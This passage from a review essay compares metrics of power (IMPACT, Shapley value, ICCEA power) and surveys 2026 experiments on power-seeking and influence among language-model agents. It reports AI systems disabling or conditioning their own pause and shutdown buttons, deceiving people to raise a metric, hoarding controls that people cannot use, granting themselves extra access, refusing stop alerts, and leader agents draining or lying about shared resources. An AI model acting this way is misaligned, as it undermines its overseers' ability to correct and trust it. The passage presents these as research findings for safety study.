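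A more serious problem is that IMPACT depends on how often a player makes each choice. A landlord who demands the same job every day has no IMPACT, because learning his choice tells us nothing new. IMPACT therefore describes where the variation in a game's results comes from, not what a player could do. Stavrianos recognised that IMPACT essentially measures variance while utility concerns expectation, and he did not know how to convert one into the other. He conjectured that IMPACT amounts to a change in POWER.

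Turner suggested a comparison with the Shapley value, which divides a total among players by averaging what each adds when they join in every possible order. Stavrianos came to suspect that the two are analogous. But they differ if we use the Shapley value to divide the variance in the odd-heads game. Knowing one or two coins doesn't help predict the result, and the last coin revealed settles it. Each coin is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the variance, while IMPACT gives all of them zero. The Shapley value seems better here, since the result does depend on all three coins.

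### ICCEA power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure the power of the people an AI system might help or harm. Their metric, "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" (ICCEA) power, is roughly a count of the goals a person can reach, given what the person knows, how well they choose and how others behave.

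A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is at home. The person either reaches it or doesn't. The states in a goal must not be reachable from one another, so that nobody can reach the same goal twice. Apart from any discount for delay, the value of a goal is then the probability of reaching it. This puts the values of different people's goals on the same scale from 0 to 1, whereas rewards in different units have no common scale.

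The calculation first predicts what the person would do if they had goal g. The person has fixed beliefs μ about how other people behave, which reflect social norms such as driving on the right. In state s, they judge an action a by

Q^m(s, g, a) = E_{others∼μ} min_{a_r∈A_r(s)} E_{s′}[U(s′, g) + γV^m(s′, g)]

Here s′ is the next state, U is 1 if s′ belongs to the goal and 0 otherwise, and V^m is the value the person expects from then on. A_r(s) is the set of actions the AI system has not ruled out by earlier commitments, and the minimum means that the person expects the AI system to take the worst of these actions.

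People also have habits and make mistakes. With probability ν, the person acts from habit. Otherwise, they choose each action with probability proportional to e^{βQ^m}, so a person with a higher β more often picks the action that looks best to them.

The system then makes a separate estimate, V^e, of how likely a person who behaves like this is to reach the goal. It uses the system's actual policy in place of the worst case, and its own predictions of other people in place of the person's beliefs. The two estimates can differ considerably. For example, someone who thinks the system will ignore them might never make a request that it would have granted. ICCEA power combines the V^e values for all possible goals:

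W = log₂ Σ_g V^e(s, g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and they suggest setting it to 2. The table shows four cases at ζ = 2.

| Situation | Chance of reaching each goal | Sum of squares | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two certain outcomes | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice between two coin tosses with four distinct results | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
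| One certain outcome and no choice | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Four equally likely outcomes and no choice | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼ | −2 bits |

If ζ were 1, the first two cases would both give 1 bit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a 2026 paper by the same researchers, argues for setting ζ to 2 because this makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes happens has log₂ k bits, and someone who leaves it entirely to chance has −log₂ k bits.

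Because of this symmetry, someone who can choose between two coin tosses has no more power by this measure than someone with only one possible outcome, and someone with no choice gains 2 bits when their random outcome becomes certain. POWER with independent uniform rewards gives 0.67, 0.62, 0.5 and 0.5 for the four cases, which seems closer to the ordinary idea of having options. An AI system that maximised W could raise it just by making people's lives more predictable.

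ICCEA power needs no distribution over rewards, but it needs a list of goals, and its value depends on how someone draws up that list. A person who can either stay at home or go to the seaside has 1 bit of power. If the list names three beaches separately and the person can reach any of them, they have 2 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that this leaves room for distortion and manipulation, and suggests treating every state as a possible goal instead. The result then depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, a problem the action log also had.

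### Expecting the worst of the AI system

Heitzig and Potham say they use the worst-case assumption for the incentives it creates rather than for realism. In one of their examples, an AI system can do task A or task B but doesn't know which one a person wants. The person can press either of two buttons.

If the system commits to doing A when the person presses button 1 and B when they press button 2, a fully rational person gets whichever task they want, so the sum of squares is 2 and W is 1 bit. If the system plans to respond the same way but makes no commitment, the person fears getting the wrong task from either button and presses one at random. Each goal then has a probability of ½, so W is −1 bit. If the system does A without waiting for a press, W is 0 bits. The system therefore does best by telling the person what each button does and then doing it.

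A commitment removes actions from A_r(s), and the minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower, so the person can count on at least as much as before. Their actual prospects improve if they use this information well and the system has committed to something useful. A promise never to help, for example, would be clear but would not improve their prospects. Heitzig and Potham prove that when there is one fully rational person, the system should commit at the outset to the policy that is best for the system anyway.

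The worst-case assumption isn't essential. In the button example, a person who averaged over the system's possible responses would also press at random. The corresponding theorem in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* assumes only that the person thinks any action the system hasn't ruled out is possible. The system commits so that the person can plan, whereas a driver in Chicken commits to make the other driver give way.

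### Adding up several people's power

For several people, the system's reward at each moment is

U_r = −(Σ_h X_h^{−ξ})^η

where X_h is the sum inside the logarithm for person h. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, and η above 1 so that the system also avoids large swings in power over time.

This makes the system strongly averse to inequality. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so X is 2 for both and the inner sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so no finite gain for the other can make up for the loss. But the protection weakens in larger groups. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5, and the system would take away one person's last choice if doing so raised the other two above 2 bits each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* shows that protecting one person against gains by k others at the same level requires 2^ξ to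 be at least k + 1, so ξ has to be about 20 for a million others.

The landlord and the widow still score the same for getting their jobs done. The threat of eviction reduces the tenant's power, and the total includes that loss but does not attribute it to the landlord. The 2026 paper does not investigate how people influence one another's power, leaving this to later work.

### How such a system would behave

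Heitzig and Potham work out what a system with this objective would do in several small situations. It would limit the number of options it offers a person. If β is 2 and each option leads to a different goal, a person has 0.63 bits of power with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. Power is lower with twenty options than with six because the person picks the wrong one too often.

It would also ask people to confirm their orders. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, the system asks for confirmation twice in the 2025 paper and once in the 2026 paper. The only difference is that the later version also discounts the first round of questions, so the exact number means little.

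A system that values people's power also has a reason to stay switched on, because its help can increase that power. In the later paper's example, a person has 100 units of power with the system's help and 90 when the system is paused. The system leaves its pause button working if it expects the chance of the person pressing it to be below about 1/11 at each step. It disables a button that would destroy the system unless the person is very unlikely to press that button.

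The paper describes these units as bits, but its calculation treats them as values of X. If they were bits, the system would disable the pause button once the probability of a press rose above about one in a thousand. The system therefore becomes less likely to allow a pause as its estimate of its own usefulness rises. Designers who want to pause such a system would have to ensure separately that they can.

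The system can also end up with more power than the people it serves. Suppose it opens boxes of switches, some with labels that people can read and others with labels that only it can. It hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay opening the next box. The objective doesn't penalise this, since it includes only human power.

A more troubling example is a version of Chicken played by two fully rational people. Each reaches their goal with probability ¾ if both cooperate and 1/6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other with probability 1/3. In an equilibrium where one defects, the defector has 0 bits and the other has −3.2. But if the system can make each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and have −0.8 bits each, which the system prefers. The two are better off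 on average, but only because the system has deceived them. Lukes would call misleading people a form of power over them, but under this measure it can count as empowering them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between people's beliefs about one another and how they behave.

The only experiment in the 2025 paper is a small gridworld in which a locked door separates a person from their goal. The system had no information about which goal was the real one and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is a sensible result, but the experiment included only one person, so it could not test the aversion to inequality or the effect of people's beliefs about one another. The 2026 paper adds axioms and proofs but no experiments.

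### The cost of assuming beliefs and norms

ICCEA power avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria, because once the model specifies what each person believes about the others, their behaviour follows. (There can still be more than one solution in environments where people return to earlier states, because a person's imperfect choices depend on how well they expect to choose later.)

The drawback is that W depends heavily on those beliefs. Suppose a driver with β = 3 believes that everyone keeps left and meets an oncoming car. The two possible goals are to pass safely and to crash.

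| What other drivers do | Chance of reaching each goal | W |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 0.95 | 0.9 bits |
| Choose a side at random | 0.50 | −1 bit |
| Keep right | 0.05 | −7.8 bits |

It is reasonable that false beliefs reduce a person's power, since a driver who is wrong about the local rule is in trouble. But a modeller who is wrong about the rule, or about what the driver believes, will get the driver's power badly wrong. The second error gets worse the more rational the model takes the driver to be, because the modelled driver acts more consistently on the wrong belief.

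This is a small problem for driving, because anyone can look up which side of the road people use. It is harder for a loan between strangers, where the borrower has power in a model that assumes trust but not in one that assumes distrust. Replacing the choice among equilibria with an assumption about norms is an improvement where people have observed those norms, but not in new situations, such as those a powerful AI system might create.

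Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce models of the world, especially of how people behave, that are convenient for the system but inaccurate, and they call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach. For instance, a system that overestimates how well people understand its commitments would count options that they cannot use. In the 2026 paper, the designer can supply any model of human behaviour, including one in which people adapt to what the system has done, but still has to find an accurate one.

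## Measuring power and influence among language-model agents

How people will treat a powerful system is hard to predict, but experimenters can put language-model agents in a similar situation and watch what the agents do. In each agent, a language model reads a description of its situation and replies with an action, such as a message or a command. Experimenters can save a simulated society of these agents, copy it, and put a different goal in the same agent's instructions in each copy. By running the copies repeatedly, they can estimate how well that agent could do on average across goals. Before starting, they have to fix a list of goals and their weights, the behaviour of the other agents, the length of the runs, and a standard for how well the agent could pursue each goal.

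### A moderator in a shared forum

Suppose several agents share a forum and will vote for one of three plans. The organisers make one agent a moderator, who can remove notices and pin them to the top of the page. The experimenter lists six goals with equal weights: publishing a notice, removing a particular notice, pinning a notice, and getting each of the three plans adopted. If reaching a goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, an agent's multi-agent POWER is its average chance of success across the six goals.

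An ordinary member can publish but cannot remove or pin anything, and can get a plan adopted half the time by arguing for it. The member's score is (1 + 0 + 0 + ½ + ½ + ½)/6, or 0.42. A moderator can always do all three. If the members treat pinned notices as they did under the previous moderator, they adopt the pinned plan 90% of the time, and the moderator's score is 0.95. But the members may suspect the new moderator of bias, ignore the pinned notice and pick a plan at random.

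| What the experimenter assumes | Ordinary member | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Six goals, members behave as before | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Six goals, members distrust the moderator | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Only the three plans, members behave as before | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Only the three plans, members distrust the moderator | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Six goals, run ends before the vote | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Six goals, members behave as before, agent can work the moderator's tools half the time | 0.42 | 0.68 |

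In the fourth row, the promotion makes the agent less powerful. An experimenter who replayed the members' old behaviour or stopped the run on Thursday would miss this. Members who are run live can also guess the agent's goal from its messages and respond to it. The list of goals can also exaggerate how much power the promotion adds. If it names ten removable notices instead of one, the ordinary member's score falls from 0.42 to 0.17, while the moderator's rises slightly, to 0.98.

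The last choice is harder with language models than with gridworld agents, because a model may refuse a goal. A model that declines to remove a rival's notice fails at that goal in every run, although it could easily have succeeded. Counting the refusal as a failure is reasonable for predicting what this agent will do, but misleading for judging how much harm a model could do with the moderator's account under different instructions.

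In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) make similar choices for real coding agents. They list 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and weight them equally. For each outcome, they look for the smallest groups of participants that can bring it about. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one other participant and ⅓ if it needs two.

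When OpenAI's Codex has to ask for approval, its assistant can bring about 318 of 599 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. Each joint outcome gets half credit, so the assistant's average score is 0.764, compared with 1 when it has full access. The half credit reflects an assumption about how often the user approves requests. If the user approved every request, the assistant could bring about 597 outcomes, and if the user refused every request, only 318. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts, so 0.764 probably understates what the assistant can do in practice.

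An agent's official role can also be a poor guide to its options. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing. Chen and colleagues found that an agent in planning mode could bring about the same 537 outcomes as one in building mode, because it could still run commands that change files.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Empowerment measures an agent's control over later states and requires no list of goals. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimate a version of it from transcripts in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. The original definition assumes the best possible way of choosing actions, while their "effective empowerment" uses the agent's actual behaviour. An agent that has many options but handles them badly therefore scores low. In one gridworld, agents scored 0.19 bits when told to reason step by step and 0.01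 bits when not.

Counting how often each state occurs does not work well with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. The researchers' method, EELMA, converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains neural networks to pick out the agent's actual observation some steps later from random observations in other runs. The networks do this once using only the present observation and once using the agent's action as well. EELMA estimates the agent's power by how much knowing the action improves the networks' ability to pick out the right observation.

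Song and colleagues checked the method in small gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The method's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. They then applied the method to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Pooling all the WebArena results gave a much weaker correlation of 0.39.

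Some high scores had little to do with ability. The model Qwen2.5-32B left the copy of Reddit for outside websites in about 40% of its runs, which gave it more places to go but did not help with its tasks. In customer-service tasks about retail orders, smaller models invented many kinds of invalid commands, and the method counted the many different error messages that resulted as control over the environment.

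The most interesting result for measuring power comes from a test in which Song and colleagues turned off the automatic login to a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the negative value reflects estimation error. The method therefore identified an important gain in access without anyone labelling it in advance, although the difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames.

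None of these experiments put the agent in a society of other agents. The customer-service tasks involve a customer, but the researchers did not measure the agent's influence over the customer, and they acknowledge that empowerment misses influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. The estimate still depends on goals, because the agent's behaviour varies with the goals in its prompts. A forum moderator whose instructions always led it to remove the same notice would have an effective empowerment of zero, because its action would never vary.

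### Having power, gaining it and seeking it

GPT-4o gained access to the shop's administration site because its task required it. Song and colleagues note that an agent with high empowerment is not necessarily seeking power.

In the forum, an agent has a moderator's power as soon as the organisers appoint it, whether or not it ever removes a notice. If members elect it because its answers helped them, it gains that power as a by-product. It seeks power if it tries to become moderator because of what moderators can do. Turner and colleagues' definition of power-seeking does not depend on motive, so it does not distinguish the last two cases.

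An experiment could separate them by offering the agent two equally good ways to complete its task, one of which would also make it a moderator. If the agent prefers that one, and the preference disappears when moderators have no special rights, the rights probably attracted it.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) use a simpler test, defining power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. They put seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in charge of a simulated Linux computer. One task was to set up a remote login service, and a model would count as seeking power if it also gave itself permanent access.

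The researchers varied whether the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether they warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each model did ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of the four combinations, making 2,800 tasks in all. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the transcripts and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, as power-seeking. Human reviewers upheld 40 of these, which lowers the rate to 1.43%.

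The termination threat did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 1% of tasks under the threat alone and 2% with neither warning, but these were only seven and fourteen cases. When the researchers told a model outright to acquire privileges and resist termination, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can recognise obvious cases. The researchers are less certain that it can recognise subtle ones. The reviewers agreed with every "benign" verdict in the sample they checked, and the researchers assumed that the rest of the 2,749 were also correct.

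The 40 cases probably also include some mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was both a tested model and the judge, accounted for about 22 of them, a corrected rate of 5.56%. It often started later tasks on its list before anyone had assigned them, and guessed what they required from their names. Azarm and colleagues regard some of this behaviour as hallucination and say that separating it out would have lowered the score.

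However, the total leaves out refusals that look like resistance to control. The researchers sometimes sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its task, along with a code from its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Counting them would have raised the rate considerably, but the refusals may have been caution. Claude treated the alert as a possible trick because it arrived as an ordinary user message, and the researchers could not send a system message partway through a conversation.

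A low rate of power-seeking in this experiment means that the models rarely took more power than the judge thought they needed. It does not mean that they had little power, since they already had extensive control of the computer.

### Unequal authority in groups

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, also simulated a community of 25 agents that worked in factories, shared resources and could attack one another. They varied the values in the agents' instructions and used a language model to count cases of power-seeking, defined as pursuing control or a surplus beyond what survival required. Removing benevolence made the population collapse quickly, and emphasising power as a value kept it small. Like SysAdmin, this study records what agents do rather than the range of things they could do.

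Other experiments give one agent more authority from the start. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a shared pool of money for up to twelve rounds. What they leave doubles after each round, up to a limit. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the others have taken. A "king" does too, and may also take everything that is left. In another version, the king tells the others how much is in the pool, and may lie.

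Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. However, kings with the same rights behaved very differently. GPT-4o as king took about 30% of the remaining money per round on average, and the pool survived in all five runs. GPT-4o-mini took 96%, and the pool collapsed after one round. The number of rounds left also mattered, since in the surviving GPT-4o runs the king took little at first and a large share only in the final round. Borah treats power as a set of rights, and he measures how the leader uses them by how much the leader takes. The agents could not punish the king or form coalitions against him, as people might.

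Leaders had the opposite effect in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). They proposed a policy for the group, saw how much each agent had taken and opened the discussion, but had no special right to take resources. Groups that elected their leaders had 55.4% higher social welfare than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. With fixed leaders, the result depended on the leader's goals. In one set of GPT-4o runs, welfare averaged 221 under a leader instructed to care about the group, 101 under a competitive leader and 118 without a leader.

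Faulkner and colleagues also measured influence by how often agents mentioned one another or chose one another to speak next. Competitive candidates often received no votes, but in groups with one leader of each type, they were not significantly less central to the conversation than the more popular candidates. They might have had influence without holding office. But mentions are weak evidence of influence, since agents may also mention someone often because they are complaining about them.

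### Influence on what others believe

A more direct approach is to follow changes in belief. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) measures how far an agent's neighbours move in the same direction after it changes its mind, and subtracts the movement expected in randomly rewired networks where the agent has the same number of neighbours. The subtraction resembles Dahl's comparison with what would have happened anyway. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes the messages an agent could see from the sources that shaped its beliefs.

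In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) model each agent as combining its original opinion with the opinions of others. They examine whether an agent's influence comes from its confidence, how confident it appears, or how well its original opinion agrees with everyone else's. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that many changes of belief leave no trace in what agents write, so an experimenter cannot rely on messages alone to study influence.

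Influence can also arise when no agent has a reason to want it. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put 24 agents in a game where one agent at a time says a meaningless five-letter label and another adds it to its memory. The prompts mentioned no reward and no goal of reaching agreement. Each group contained a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and each model began with its own label in memory. In all seven families, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, none clearly dominated.

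Minegishi and colleagues suggest that stronger models respond more consistently to whichever label is most common in their memory, so a few contrary messages have less effect on what they say. That would explain how they influence other models without trying to persuade them. But the experiment does not show how many outcomes a strong model could bring about. Testing this would require asking the model to get each label adopted in turn, including those other models started with, and recording how often it succeeded.
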